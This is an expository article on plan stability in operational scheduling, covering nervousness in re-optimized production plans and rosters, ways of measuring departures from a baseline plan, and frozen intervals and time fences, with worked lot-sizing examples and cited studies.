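# Plan stability and minimal-perturbation re-optimization in operational scheduling

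## Why a re-optimized plan changes so much

Operational scheduling is the planning of day-to-day work, such as deciding which machine makes which product this week, which nurse covers which shift, or which ship goes on patrol. Factories, hospitals, airlines and armed forces do much of this with optimization software, which they run again when their data change. The new plan is the best one for the new data, but it is often very different from the plan people had already begun to follow. Plan stability is how close the new plan is to the old one, under some stated measure. Many organizations accept a worse score to get a more stable plan.

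### Planning models and the rolling horizon

A planning model consists of the quantities a planner may choose (the decisions), the rules any workable plan must obey (the constraints), and the score, usually a cost, that ranks the workable plans (the objective).

*Learning to reoptimize* (Lerouge, Lodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical production model for a factory. Its main decisions are how much of each item to make on each machine in each period, and whether to set up the machine for that item. Opening stock plus production must cover demand and closing stock, except for sales the factory chooses to lose, and no machine can run for more hours than it has available. The objective is the total cost of setups, production, storage and lost sales.

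A staff roster has the same parts. *Real time planning*, a guide from the scheduling-software company Timefold, describes a restaurant that needs four waiters on a typical night: one from 16:00 to 20:00, two from 17:00 to 21:00 and one from 18:00 to 22:00. The decisions are who takes which shift, the constraints include when each waiter is available, and the objective might be total wages or the number of unwelcome shifts.

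Planners rarely solve such a model only once. They use a rolling horizon, in which they plan many periods ahead, carry out the first, then move the window forward and plan again. Re-optimization means solving the problem again with updated data. Changes are counted from the baseline plan, which is the plan already published or in use when the problem is solved again. *Optimization and Persistence* (Brown, Dell and Wood, 1997) reports that planners at the cereal maker Kellogg solved a 20-week production model every Sunday morning, and the first planned week began the next day. *Improving Plan Stability in Semiconductor Manufacturing Through Stochastic Optimization* (Weijers, Sluijter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip maker NXP re-optimizes its wafer plan weekly over a two-year horizon.

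Only the first period of each plan turns into production before the next run, but other people act on the later periods too, so changing those periods disrupts them. Suppliers buy raw material based on the later periods, and nurses arrange their private lives around a published roster. Timefold's *Repeated planning* gives three weeks as an example of the notice nurses need.

### New data and new disruptions

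Practitioners call frequent or large changes between successive plans "nervousness", especially when small changes in the data cause them. Some of the causes lie outside the model. At NXP, Weijers and colleagues list orders that customers delay or expedite, market cycles and inaccurate forecasts on the demand side, and changes in capacity, yield and quality on the supply side. Each forecast revision creates a gap between planned supply and expected demand, which planners must close by revising the supply plan (*Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, 2026).

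A small change in the inputs can cause a disproportionately large change in the plan. Kellogg also had a strategic version of its model, with an 18-month horizon. When planners changed the distant demand estimates for only a few products, the new solution moved production between months, plants and products, and managers complained that the system was too "nervous". Better forecasting may not solve this problem. In *Correlating MRP system nervousness with forecast errors*, Ho and Ireland (1998) ran a simulation and found that forecast errors did not necessarily make schedules less stable.

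Unlike a revised forecast, a disruption can make the baseline plan unworkable. In the factory model of Lerouge and colleagues, a breakdown sets a machine's available hours to zero for several periods, and all the work planned on it in those periods has to be removed. A waiter who calls in sick similarly leaves shifts unfilled in the restaurant's roster. Some change is then unavoidable, but re-optimization tends to change much more of the plan than the disruption requires.

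A clear example comes from the US Coast Guard's First District in the summer of 1994. The district used an optimization model to assign 16 cutters to weekly patrols, maintenance and training over a quarter while minimizing total transit time. After it had approved the schedule, a planned three-week absence of one cutter, the *Sanibel*, was postponed by three weeks. Brown and colleagues report that the re-optimized schedule added or deleted 52 patrol weeks, across 11 of the 16 cutters and 12 of the 13 weeks. When they solved a version of the model that favored the published assignments, the new schedule had only 11 such changes, five of them to the *Sanibel*, and used no more transit hours than the original. A workable schedule therefore needed at most 11 changes, and the 41 additional changes either reduced transit time or had no benefit.

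### When the horizon gains a period

Nervousness can arise even when every forecast is correct. Each time the window rolls forward, it takes in a new last period, and demand in that period can change the best decision for today. Kazan, Nagi and Rump (2000), in *New lot-sizing formulations for less nervous production schedules*, call this the horizon effect and distinguish it from the forecast effect, in which the figures already inside the window also change.

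A small lot-sizing problem, which involves deciding when and how much to produce, illustrates the horizon effect. A factory makes one product. Each setup costs 120, and holding one unit in stock for one period costs 1. Demand is 50 units in each of four periods. Producing everything in period 1 costs 420, with 120 for setup and 300 for storage. Producing in every period costs 480, all for setups. The best plan produces 100 units in period 1 and 100 in period 3. It costs 340, with 240 for the two setups and 100 for storing 50 units from each batch for one period.

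Now a fifth period appears, with demand of 60. Nothing about the first four periods has changed. These are the three cheapest plans:

| Production periods | Order sizes | Setup cost | Holding cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 150, 110 | 240 | 210 | 450 |
| 1 and 3 | 100, 160 | 240 | 220 | 460 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 100, 100, 60 | 360 | 100 | 460 |

The best plan now produces in periods 1 and 4, and the first order, which the factory is about to start, rises from 100 to 150 units. The cause is the 60 units of new demand in period 5. If the second run stayed in period 3, those units would be stored for two periods. Moving the run to period 4 cuts that to one period and removes the need to store period 4's own demand. The factory must then make period 3's demand in period 1 and store it for two periods, but total storage cost still falls by 10.

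Keeping production in periods 1 and 3 costs 460, while the best plan for the updated data costs 450. The accepted loss, which is the difference between the two plans on the original objective, is therefore 10, or 2.2%. Adding a third run in period 5 also costs 460 and leaves both original orders unchanged.

The jump is so large because, in an optimal plan for one product with no capacity limit, each run covers the demand of a whole number of periods, as Wagner and Whitin proved in 1958. The first order can therefore be 50, 100 or 150 units, but nothing in between. If the demand in period 5 is below 50, the best first order stays at 100. Between 50 and 70, it is 150. Above 70, a third setup becomes worthwhile and it falls back to 100. If the forecast drifted from 45 to 60 to 75, today's order would rise by half and then fall back, although holding it at 100 throughout would never cost more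 than 10 extra. Carlson, Jucker and Kropp (1979), in *Less Nervous MRP Systems*, reported that people often attributed the Wagner–Whitin method's limited use in real production scheduling to this extreme sensitivity.

### Corners and ties

The optimal plan can jump even in models without yes-or-no decisions such as setups. A linear program minimizes c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where x is the list of decisions, c holds their costs, b holds limits such as demands and capacities, and A records how much of each limit a decision uses up. With two decisions, the workable plans fill a polygon, and the lowest cost lies at one of its corners, or extreme points. A slight change in costs can make a distant corner the lowest-cost plan.

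Suppose a factory needs 100 units and has two production lines, each able to make all of them. Line A costs 10.00 per unit and line B costs 10.01, so the best plan puts all 100 units on line A. If line A's cost rises to 10.02, the best plan moves all 100 units to line B, even though this saves only 0.1% (a total of 1,001 instead of 1,002).

Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026) proved in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* that the exactly optimal decisions of a linear program can jump as costs vary. Accepting near-optimal plans, those whose score lies within a stated tolerance of the best, restores continuity for any tolerance above zero, however small. If the factory accepts any plan within 2 of the minimum, it can leave all 100 units on line A for now and shift them gradually if the cost gap widens. For changes in b, Istace and colleagues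 found that the decisions of a linear program respond continuously to demand and capacity. The lot-sizing plan jumps after a smooth change in demand because its setup decision is yes-or-no.

A plan can also change without improving, because several plans may be equally good. If two waiters can each work either the 16:00 or the 18:00 shift at the same wage, swapping them doesn't change the score. The software may return one roster on Monday and the other on Tuesday just because the names in the input were in a different order. Large industrial models have many such ties. Weijers and colleagues cite these ties, along with the tendency to choose extreme points, as reasons why linear programs produce variable plans even from fairly stable data. When plans tie exactly, choosing the one closest to the baseline plan doesn't worsen the score.

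### From products to components

The word "nervousness" comes from material requirements planning (MRP), which calculates component orders from a master schedule of the finished products due each week. MRP multiplies those quantities by the bill of materials (the list of parts in each product), subtracts the stock on hand, and places each order early enough to allow for its lead time. It then repeats the procedure for the parts of those parts. In 1975, Steele applied the term to "excessive changes to low-level requirements" when the master schedule had not changed in any major way (quoted in Greenwood, 2001, *Sources and Propagation of Schedule Volatility in an MRP System*).

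A change to an order for a finished product can grow as it passes down to the components, partly because each unit may need several of the same part. In the example electronics factory in *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026), each monitor needs two boards and each board needs two chips. If the product in the five-period example were such a monitor, raising the first order by 50 would require 100 more boards and 200 more chips before assembly could begin. Blackburn, Kropp and Millen (1986), in *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems*, write that nervousness can be particularly disruptive in such multi-level processes because a change in the size or timing of an order at one level can alter the orders at others.

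Lot sizes add to the effect. Greenwood gives an example in which customers take two units of a product per week. The factory builds one subassembly in lots of five. That subassembly contains a second one, which is built in lots of 12. A customer then asks for a single unit in week 4 instead of week 5. That one unit exhausts the stock of the first subassembly a week early, which triggers a new lot of five, which triggers a new lot of 12. Moving half a week of demand has therefore made the supplier of a purchased part see an order for 12 pieces, or six weeks of demand, a week earlier.

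Greenwood also measured this in practice, at the aerospace supplier Hamilton Sundstrand, where a weekly MRP run issued new schedules to suppliers. He followed 2,020 purchased parts through 15 successive schedules and compared the requirements before and after the system grouped them into lots:

| | Before lot sizing | After lot sizing |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per part per week | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Average size of a change | 6 weeks of demand | 21 weeks of demand |

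Lot sizing made changes rarer and much larger. A few extreme parts inflate the 21-week average, and half of the parts had average changes of six weeks or less. Greenwood also had trouble estimating weekly demand, but errors in that estimate cancel out in the ratio of the two columns for each part. The ratio followed the lot sizes closely. It was about 1 for parts ordered in weekly lots, 3 to 4 for eight-week lots and about 5 for 17-week lots. The company had first blamed its staff and tightened the rules for changing orders by hand, with no noticeable improvement. The weekend MRP run was making far more changes than people made during the week.

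### Refusing the better plan

Firms often prefer not to respond to minor shifts in timing or quantity, even when they are aware of them, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *MRP Management*. Timefold's *responding to disruptions with real time replanning* ranks clear communication and avoiding chaotic changes above an optimal plan when a disruption hits a staff schedule. In the experience of Brown and colleagues, managers normally prefer a usable solution to a mathematically optimal one.

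The factory manager who keeps the first order at 100 units knowingly gives up 2.2%. This looks like mild optimization, which means deliberately pursuing a goal well enough instead of maximizing its measured score. But Carlson and colleagues added the cost of changing the schedule to the costs of setups and storage, and once the objective includes that cost, keeping the plan unchanged may be the optimum. Firms that knowingly refuse a better-scoring plan may therefore be showing a tolerance for mild optimization, or they may be correcting a score that left something out.

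## Measuring how far a new plan departs from the old one

To trade stability against cost, a firm has to measure stability, and it can do so in many ways. In the Coast Guard example, the measure was the number of patrol weeks added or deleted. A supplier of raw material would care more about how much the order quantity changed, and a customer about how late the order will be. Two reasonable measures can rank the same two plans in opposite order, so the choice of measure partly decides who bears the changes.

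### Changed assignments and affected people

The simplest measure is the number of assignments that differ between the baseline plan and the new plan, known as the Hamming distance. If the baseline plan gives task i to a(i), and the new plan gives it to a′(i), then

H = number of tasks i for which a′(i) ≠ a(i).

This suits staff rosters, where each change means telling somebody and all changes are about equally troublesome. But the result depends on what planners count as a task. Suppose two waiters swap their 16:00 and 18:00 shifts. Two shifts now have a different waiter, so H is 2. Optimization models often store a roster as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each waiter and a column for each shift, and the swap changes four cells. The Coast Guard's count also counts some changes twice, since moving a patrol to the following week deletes one patrol week and adds another.

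A manager may care more about how many people a revision reaches:

P = number of people with at least one changed assignment.

Moving ten of one driver's start times counts as ten changes, and so does moving one start time for each of ten drivers. P, the number of drivers affected, is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. Minimizing P keeps most of the staff undisturbed, but it can also give all the changes to one driver. To avoid this, a firm can instead limit the number of changes for any one person.

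Both counts treat every change as a harm. If the two waiters asked for their swap, H is still 2, while a plan that ignores their request gets a perfect score of 0. Planners can give requested changes a weight of zero if the requests were recorded. Workers may even like some instability. Harrison (1997), in *Investigating the Sources and Causes of Schedule Instability*, compared two production processes and found that the more stable one had advantages in quality and productivity, but the less stable one gave its workers more discretion.

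### Shifts in time and changes of order

On a factory floor, a job often keeps its machine and moves in time. Leus and Herroelen, in *A branch-and-bound algorithm for stable scheduling in single-machine production systems*, explain who relies on the published times. The factory uses them to book key staff and equipment, order materials, plan maintenance and promise deliveries to customers. Their measure is

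Σ c(j) · (S(j) − s(j)),

where s(j) is the published start of job j, S(j) is its average actual start over the possible disruptions, and c(j) is the cost of each hour of delay. A planner can set c(j) high for a job with an impatient customer or a scarce crew. Only delays count, because Leus and Herroelen assume that no job can start before its published time, when its tools and parts may not have arrived.

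*Single machine rescheduling for new orders* (Rener, Salassa and T'kindt, 2023) uses two measures without cost weights. If job j finishes at C(j) in the baseline plan and C′(j) in the new one, the measures are the total shift, Σ |C′(j) − C(j)|, and the largest shift, max |C′(j) − C(j)|. For a job of fixed length that runs without interruption, the shift in its finish equals the shift in its start.

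They give an example in which these measures disagree. A machine is due to run an eight-hour job and then a two-hour job, which finish at hours 8 and 10. New work then occupies the machine until hour 10. The planner can keep the old order or run the short job first:

| | Long job finishes | Short job finishes | Total shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old order | 18 (10 later) | 20 (10 later) | 20 | 10 |
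| Short job first | 20 (12 later) | 12 (2 later) | 14 | 12 |

Reversing the jobs gives a smaller total shift, because it takes eight hours off the delay for the short job's customer and adds two hours to the other customer's. Keeping the old order gives a smaller largest shift, which protects the customer who would wait longest. Rener and colleagues proved more generally that if an acceptable schedule exists that keeps the old jobs in their original order, then one such schedule minimizes the largest shift. Minimizing the total shift may require a new order.

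Planners can also measure the change in sequence by counting the pairs of jobs that now run in the opposite order. In the example, keeping the old order scores 0, even though both jobs are 10 hours late, and reversing it scores 1. This measure suits workers who have laid out tools and materials for a series of jobs and can tolerate a delay as long as the jobs come in the order they prepared for.

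Absolute shifts count finishing early as much as finishing late. Rener and colleagues describe a case where no old job may shift by more than five hours. Moving a short job forward would make it finish six hours earlier than planned, so the best schedule leaves the machine idle for an hour first. Only one job then misses its due date, compared with two in the best schedule that respects the limit without the pause. The pause is sensible if the material for the short job arrives at a fixed time, but otherwise it wastes an hour just to satisfy the measure.

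### Whether an order exists and how large it is

In production planning, a change can affect whether there is an order in a given period or only its size. De Kok and Inderfurth separated the two in 1997. As Inderfurth (2024), in *Analytical Planning Stability Research*, explains, "setup-oriented" stability concerns the first kind of change and "quantity-oriented" stability the second. With q(t) for the old quantity in period t and q′(t) for the new one, the underlying changes are:

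- setup changes: the number of periods in which one of q(t) and q′(t) is zero and the other is not;
- quantity changes: Σ |q′(t) − q(t)|.

The setup count matters most to the crew that prepares the machine. Suppliers and warehouse staff have more reason to care about the quantities. In the five-period example, re-optimization raises the first order from 100 to 150 units. The crew still prepares the machine in period 1, so the setup count for that period is 0, but the supplier has to find 50% more material.

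De Kok and Inderfurth derived formulas for both kinds of stability for a single product with random demand. They divided each measure of change by its largest possible value, so a stability of 100% means no change and 0% means the largest possible change. Under one of the ordering rules they studied, the planner orders a multiple of a fixed lot whenever stock falls to a set level. Setup-oriented stability for the coming period then approaches 100% when lots are very small, because there is an order in every period, and when they are very large, because there is hardly ever an order. It is lowest when a lot covers between one and two periods of average demand. The minimum is 87% if the variance of demand is a quarter of its squared mean, and 57% if it is twice the squared mean. Quantity-oriented stability, however, is the same for every lot size, so whether a different lot size would make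 the plan more stable depends on which measure is used.

The contrast is even sharper for a rule that tops stock up to a fixed level at regular intervals. The order dates never move, so setup-oriented stability is 100% as long as there is always some demand, but the order sizes still change when actual demand differs from the forecast.

### Giving near periods more weight

A factory can usually absorb a change to next month's production more easily than a change to tomorrow's. Kabak and Ornek (2009) published a measure that gives earlier periods more weight, and Weijers and colleagues adapted it to the wafer plan at NXP. They take the absolute change in the planned quantity of each product p in each period t, multiply it by a weight W(t), and add up the results:

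D = Σ |Q′(p,t) − Q(p,t)| · W(t), with W(t) = A · t^(−B), A = 1.5 and B = 1.2.

Periods have to be counted from 1, because the published formula starts its sum at t = 0, where the weight is undefined. The first five weights are 1.50, 0.65, 0.40, 0.28 and 0.22. The weight falls to 0.03 by week 26, the end of the horizon in NXP's simulation, so a change in week 1 counts about 50 times as much as the same change in week 26.

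In the five-period example, the baseline plan makes 100 units in period 1 and 100 in period 3. Re-optimization adds 50 units in period 1, removes 100 in period 3 and adds 110 in period 4. These changes total 260 units, and their weighted total is 50 × 1.50 + 100 × 0.40 + 110 × 0.28, or about 146. The period 1 change accounts for less than a fifth of the changed units but just over half of the weighted total. Keeping the old production periods adds 60 units in period 3 and changes nothing else, for a weighted total of about 24.

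Here are the three cheapest plans under several measures:

| Production periods | 1 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 450 | 460 | 460 |
| Setup changes, period 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Setup changes, all periods | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Units changed, period 1 only | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Units changed, all periods | 260 | 60 | 60 |
| Weighted units changed | 146 | 24 | 13 |

The re-optimized plan is the least stable on every measure that distinguishes the plans, but the two plans that cost 460 are harder to rank. Counting setups favors the plan that produces in periods 1 and 3, the total number of units gives a tie, and the weighted total favors the plan with three runs, because its only change is at the end of the horizon. Planners might also leave out period 5, since the baseline plan did not cover it, and the plan with three runs would then have no changes.

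The smooth decline in the weights is a simplification too. A supplier that needs eight weeks to buy material can respond no better to a change in week 7 than to one in week 1, but the change in week 7 has only a tenth of the weight. NXP took its values of A and B from Kabak and Ornek.

Weijers and colleagues divide D by its largest value across all planning cycles and all the planning methods they compare. The stability score, which lies between 0 and 1, is 1 minus the average of these ratios. A multiplies both the numerator and denominator of each ratio, so it cancels out and only B affects the score.

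The score is also relative to the worst case in the comparison. If the five-period example had only the first two plans, re-optimizing would score 0 and keeping the old production periods would score 0.84. Adding a third plan that departs further from the old one would raise both scores without changing either plan. A score of 0.8 at NXP therefore cannot be compared with a 0.8 from another company. Dividing by the largest possible change, as de Kok and Inderfurth did, avoids this problem, but planners then have to know that maximum.

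### The number of revisions

People who receive a plan also have to deal with each new version of it. The simplest way to measure this work is to count the planning cycles in which the plan changed. If an order goes from 100 to 150 and back to 100, the first and last versions are identical, but the supplier has had to handle two revisions.

Sivadasan, Smart and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing schedule instability by identifying and omitting complexity-adding information flows*, list what handling a revised schedule involves: recording the new version, deciding whether to react, and perhaps rescheduling other customers' work. They also cite Inman and Gonsalvez's 1997 study of an automotive supply chain on the extra costs of record keeping, material handling and management intervention.

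Their own measure is of how unpredictable the revisions are. They compare successive versions of a schedule and sort the changes that need action into bands by size. If p is the share of these changes in a band, they sum −p · log₂ p over the bands. They then multiply this sum by the proportion of comparisons that need action and by the number of comparisons per week. When every comparison needs action, changes split evenly between two bands give one bit per comparison. Changes that always fall in the same band give zero, however large they are, because the recipient knows what to expect.

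Sivadasan and colleagues applied this to a bottle-filling plant and its bottle supplier, using ten weeks of data on eight products. The plant sent a 13-week forecast, an instruction for the following week, a more detailed weekly requirement and a daily requirement. With all four messages, the index was 1.93 bits per week. Omitting the instruction for the following week lowered it by 13%, to 1.68. Omitting the weekly requirement instead raised it to 7.44, because large corrections would then have arrived only the day before delivery, so fewer revisions can make a schedule harder to follow. These figures are recalculations from recorded schedules and assume that the plant would have left its other messages unchanged.

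### How unstable real schedules are

Most research on nervousness relied on experiments, so there was very little field evidence when *Schedule Nervousness in a Manufacturing System* (Pujawan, 2004) studied a shoe manufacturer in Indonesia. Much of the evidence since then comes from the car industry, where manufacturers regularly send suppliers schedules of the parts they expect to need.

Jonsson, Kjellberg and Bystedt (2025), in *Metrics development for the visualisation and prediction of material delivery schedule variations*, analyzed schedules that four European automotive suppliers had received, mostly between 2016 and 2018. The data sets ranged from about 279,000 to 11.6 million records. Depending on the supplier, between 12% and 57% of schedules changed in the last 14 days before delivery. The researchers chose 14 days because these suppliers' plans were supposed to be frozen for about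 that long on average.

They also compared the scheduled quantities with those in the schedule one week before delivery. The average error per item was 15–30% four weeks ahead and 20–50% eight to ten weeks ahead. The German Association of the Automotive Industry rates accuracy below 90% as bad for schedules three to eight weeks ahead, so by that standard all four suppliers received bad schedules on average.

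Items vary widely around the averages. At one supplier, more than half of the items had no schedule changes in the last 20 weeks, and 5% of item-customer combinations accounted for 80% of the late changes. At another, fewer than 20% of items had no schedule changes.

Jonsson and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation came from changes to or from zero, which is similar to the setup measure. The proportion was relatively high at three of the suppliers but very low at the fourth, which delivered most items daily and so rarely had a zero. A change to or from zero may only move an order to another week, without changing how much the customer needs overall. The suppliers then tried a dashboard with these measures for six months in 2021. None used the nervousness measure, and the researchers thought this was partly because the staff did not understand it.

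The problem also occurs outside the car industry. Childerhouse, Disney and Towill (2009), in *The Effects of Schedule Volatility on Supply Chain Performance*, examined 59 value streams, each covering the steps needed to supply a particular product. They compared forecasts made one month ahead with what customers eventually called for. The average error was 31% in the 22 automotive cases and 38% in the 37 others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample was not random, and the authors warn that it may not be representative.

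Childerhouse and colleagues also reproduce figures from a survey by Liker and Wu (2000) on how much carmakers changed their parts orders one day ahead. The change was 19% at General Motors, 10% at Ford and 3% at Chrysler, but only 1–2% at Honda, Nissan and Toyota. Because the companies sold in the same market, Childerhouse and colleagues conclude that the carmakers' own systems must generate the volatility. The comparison does not isolate the effect of planning software, because the companies also ran their factories differently.

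Most of these figures measure how far a schedule was from the final order, which is not quite the same as nervousness. If an order rises and then returns to its original size, a forecast made before both changes shows no error. Greenwood's study of Hamilton Sundstrand avoided this problem by comparing each weekly schedule with the one before. But even a perfect record of revisions doesn't distinguish avoidable changes from unavoidable ones. To do that, planners have to solve the same updated problem again with a preference for the old plan, as Brown and colleagues did for the Coast Guard.

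## Choosing when to re-plan and what to freeze

Brown and colleagues removed 41 avoidable changes from the Coast Guard's revised schedule by giving the optimizer a preference for the published assignments. Many firms use the blunter method of deciding in advance when to re-optimize and which part of the plan the optimizer may not change.

### When to solve again

Kellogg and NXP both re-planned once a week. With a fixed date, suppliers and staff know when the plan might change, and the firm can combine a week of new data into one revision. But the response to a breakdown on Monday may have to wait until Sunday. A firm can instead re-plan after events such as a breakdown, a sick call or an urgent order. It then responds faster, but people receive revisions at irregular times.

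Another option is to re-plan only when the change in the data, or the saving from a new plan, exceeds a threshold. The saving is usually the better guide. In the five-period example, a rise in the period 5 forecast from 49 to 51 changes the best first order, but switching saves only 1. The saving never exceeds 2.2%, so a planner who ignores savings below 3% would keep the original order however much the forecast moved. The planner still has to run the optimizer to find the saving, so a threshold on savings reduces the number of new plans people receive but not the number of runs.

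According to Kazan and colleagues, Ho and Carter tested several procedures for filtering out changes, including one based on the cost of changing the schedule. They concluded that a suitable filter could improve performance when combined with the right lot-sizing rule.

### How far the frozen interval reaches

The frozen interval is the near part of the horizon in which re-optimization may not change the plan. Lin, Krajewski and colleagues (1994), in *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling*, explain how it fits with the other intervals in a factory's master schedule. Suppose the factory re-plans every R periods and freezes the next F periods each time. By the next run, R of those periods have passed and F − R remain frozen. The new run freezes R more, starting F − R periods away, so F − R is the shortest notice that anyone gets of a newly fixed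 order. A hospital that publishes rosters weekly and wants to give nurses three weeks' notice has to freeze four weeks.

The plan must also extend well beyond the frozen interval. A product's cumulative lead time, C, is the time needed to buy its materials and make its components and the product itself, along the slowest path. Lin and colleagues give the minimum length of the plan as

R + max(F, C).

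If C is 12 weeks and the factory re-plans every two weeks, it needs a 14-week plan, even if it freezes only the first five weeks. With a shorter plan, some orders would first appear too late for the factory to buy their materials at the normal pace, and it would have to rush an order in every planning cycle.

Departments often disagree about these settings. As Lin and colleagues point out, manufacturing may want a long frozen interval to keep costs down, while marketing may want a short one so that customers can change their orders.

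Production planning systems mark the intervals with time fences, dates at which the rules for changing the plan become stricter. According to *Melting the ice cube*, a practitioner's article on frozen plans, a master schedule often covers 12 weeks, six months or a year, divided by time fences. Lin and colleagues describe firms that set a prohibitive cost on changes inside the first fence and lower penalties beyond each later one, so orders outside the frozen interval can still have some protection. Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *Master production schedule time interval strategies in make-to-order supply chains*, distinguish "liquid" orders from less flexible "slushy" ones.

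Timefold's *Continuous planning* divides a staff roster in a similar way:

| Part of the timeline | Contents | Can a normal run change it? |
|---|---|---|
| History | Past shifts | No |
| Published | Shifts that staff already know about | No |
| Final draft | Shifts that the next run will publish | Yes, one last time |
| Later draft | Shifts further ahead | Yes, probably several times |
| Unplanned | Shifts beyond the planning window | Not yet in the plan |

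The optimizer needs some of the history because past shifts affect what is allowed now. For example, someone who has worked three weekends in a row may be due a free one. The optimizer also needs the later draft to avoid using up scarce staff too early. A roster that puts everyone with a rare skill on duty at the end of this week may look fine but leave no workable roster for next week. Managers don't usually show staff the later draft, because it changes too much.

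In Timefold's example, the software plans 12 days at a time, publishes the first four, and runs again four days later. Each day therefore appears in three successive plans, twice as a draft and then once as published. F and R are both four days, so F − R is zero and the first shifts in each published batch begin almost immediately. An employer whose staff need more notice has to publish further ahead.

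### Which decisions to fix

Planners can also fix single assignments, which Timefold calls pinning. A manager might pin one waiter's Saturday shift in the draft and let the optimizer arrange everything else around it. Pinning can also stop changes from spreading. In Timefold's hospital example, new data on five bed assignments causes an unrelated one to move, which a pin would have prevented. But pinning doesn't help when a waiter is too sick to work the assigned shift. When an exception like this affects the published roster, Timefold recommends a separate procedure that repairs the roster with as little disruption as possible.

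In a factory, planners can freeze the timing of production, the quantity, or both. Lin and colleagues freeze both. They contrast this with Yano and Carlson's approach, which freezes the timing over the whole schedule and relies on safety stock, extra stock held against unexpected demand. Kazan and colleagues describe an approach by Aull and LaForge that also freezes the timing but lets quantities change within limits. In the five-period example, freezing only the timing would keep the runs in periods 1 and 3 and let the second run grow from 100 to 160 units.

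The frozen interval can also be set as a number of periods or a number of orders. In the four-period baseline plan, freezing two periods fixes the order in period 1 and the empty period after it, while freezing two orders fixes the orders in periods 1 and 3. In *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987) found that freezing by orders gave better results. This is likely because an order-based interval ends when a batch runs out, so the next plan doesn't start with part of a batch left in stock.

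### Freezing when demand is known

The early experiments left out forecast errors, so every change came from the horizon effect. In 1986, *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* used simulations to compare five remedies:

- freezing the schedule within the planning horizon;
- ordering components "lot-for-lot", which means ordering exactly what each period needs;
- holding safety stock;
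- forecasting demand beyond the end of the horizon;
- adding a cost for schedule changes.

Freezing and the change cost performed best under most conditions. Safety stock and lot-for-lot ordering were not cost-effective. This makes sense for safety stock, because the simulations had no unexpected demand for it to cover. Lot-for-lot ordering makes component orders more stable but gives up the savings from larger batches.

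A year later, Sridharan and colleagues varied the length of the frozen interval, the length of the horizon and the freezing method. Freezing up to half the horizon had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs under a wide range of conditions. In the five-period example, freezing all four old periods costs no more than freezing only the first, because the factory can add a run in period 5.

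Their result was for a single production level. Zhao and Lee, in *Freezing the master production schedule for material requirements planning systems* (1993), simulated a company that made two products from separate sets of components, and they tested freezing all or part of the horizon. When demand was known, freezing more of the horizon reduced cost and instability without affecting service, so freezing all of it was best. Freezing more than half the horizon is therefore not always expensive.

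Freezing can save money in such a system because component orders depend on the master schedule. Lin and colleagues explain that increasing a production lot can require extra setups and rushed purchases, or force the factory to take parts meant for another product. Decreasing it can leave components in stock and machines idle. A lot-sizing method that looks only at the finished product ignores these costs, so a plan it calculates to be cheaper can cost the factory more overall. In a later study with known demand, Zhao and Lee again found that freezing by orders was preferable in multilevel systems.

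### Freezing when forecasts change

With uncertain demand, freezing can also save money by preventing the factory from reacting to a forecast that will soon change again. Suppose the forecast for period 5 is 60 when the factory has to decide on its first order. The forecast then settles at 45, 60 or 75 in time for the factory to adjust its later orders. These are the lowest total costs it can achieve:

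| Final demand in period 5 | First order raised to 150 | First order kept at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 435 | 430 |
| 60 | 450 | 460 |
| 75 | 465 | 460 |

Raising the first order saves 10 if the forecast is right and loses 5 if it is wrong. If these are the only possible outcomes, and ignoring any cost of disruption, the factory should raise the order only when the forecast has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

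But freezing a plan also prevents useful responses. Suppose that under the original four-period plan, customers ask for 80 units instead of 50 at the start of period 2, and the factory has 50 in stock. If it can change the plan, it can bring the period 3 run forward and serve everyone for 100 in extra storage costs. If period 2 is frozen, it delivers 30 units late or loses those sales. Freezing is cheaper only if each late unit or lost sale costs less than about 3.33.

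Safety stock can cover such surprises, but a longer frozen interval requires more of it. If forecast errors are independent from period to period, with standard deviation σ, the total error over F periods has standard deviation σ√F. Quadrupling the frozen interval then doubles the required safety stock. The increase is steeper if forecasts are less accurate further ahead, as Lin and colleagues assume.

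Lin and colleagues weighed the cost of safety stock against the cost of changing the schedule. Using formulas they had checked against simulations, they studied one product with average demand of 50 units per period, a 90% service target and no capacity limit. They varied the product structure (cumulative lead time of 12 or 21 periods), the cost of changes (low or high) and the forecast error (low or high). When changes were expensive, minimizing total cost required a frozen interval at least as long as the cumulative lead time. When changes cost a tenth as much, the shortest possible interval was best. Larger forecast errors made the choice of interval more important but hardly altered which one was best, because they increased both the safety stock needed and the size of schedule changes.

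Simulations by Kadipasaoglu and Sridharan also suggest using the lead time to decide how much of the schedule to freeze. *Alternative approaches for reducing schedule instability in multistage manufacturing under demand uncertainty* (1995) compared freezing, safety stock of finished products and lot-for-lot ordering of components. Freezing was the most effective at reducing both instability and cost as the frozen interval came to cover the cumulative lead time, and it was the least sensitive to operating conditions.

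Zhao and Lee found less favorable results when they added uncertain demand to their 1993 simulations. Freezing a larger share of the horizon still reduced instability, but it often raised costs and worsened service. When they froze by periods, freezing the whole horizon gave the most stable schedule and the worst service, while freezing a quarter gave the best service. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Zhao and Lee measured the frozen interval as a share of the planning horizon, and that share can be longer or shorter than the lead time. Their simulated company also lost every sale it could not fill from stock, which makes an inflexible plan more costly than if customers waited.

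The loss of service from freezing orders is partly predictable. In *A model to estimate service levels* (1994), Sridharan and LaForge derived a formula for the expected service level when a given number of orders is frozen. They tested it in simulations and concluded that freezing reduced service less than people might expect.

Wafer fabrication shows why a long lead time doesn't always justify a long frozen interval. Weijers and colleagues report that patterning wafers typically takes 10–15 weeks, and that factories start most of this work based on forecasts. A long frozen interval protects work in progress but also commits the factory to old forecasts. Weijers and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ziarnetzky and colleagues in which frozen periods made wafer plans more stable but reduced expected profit.

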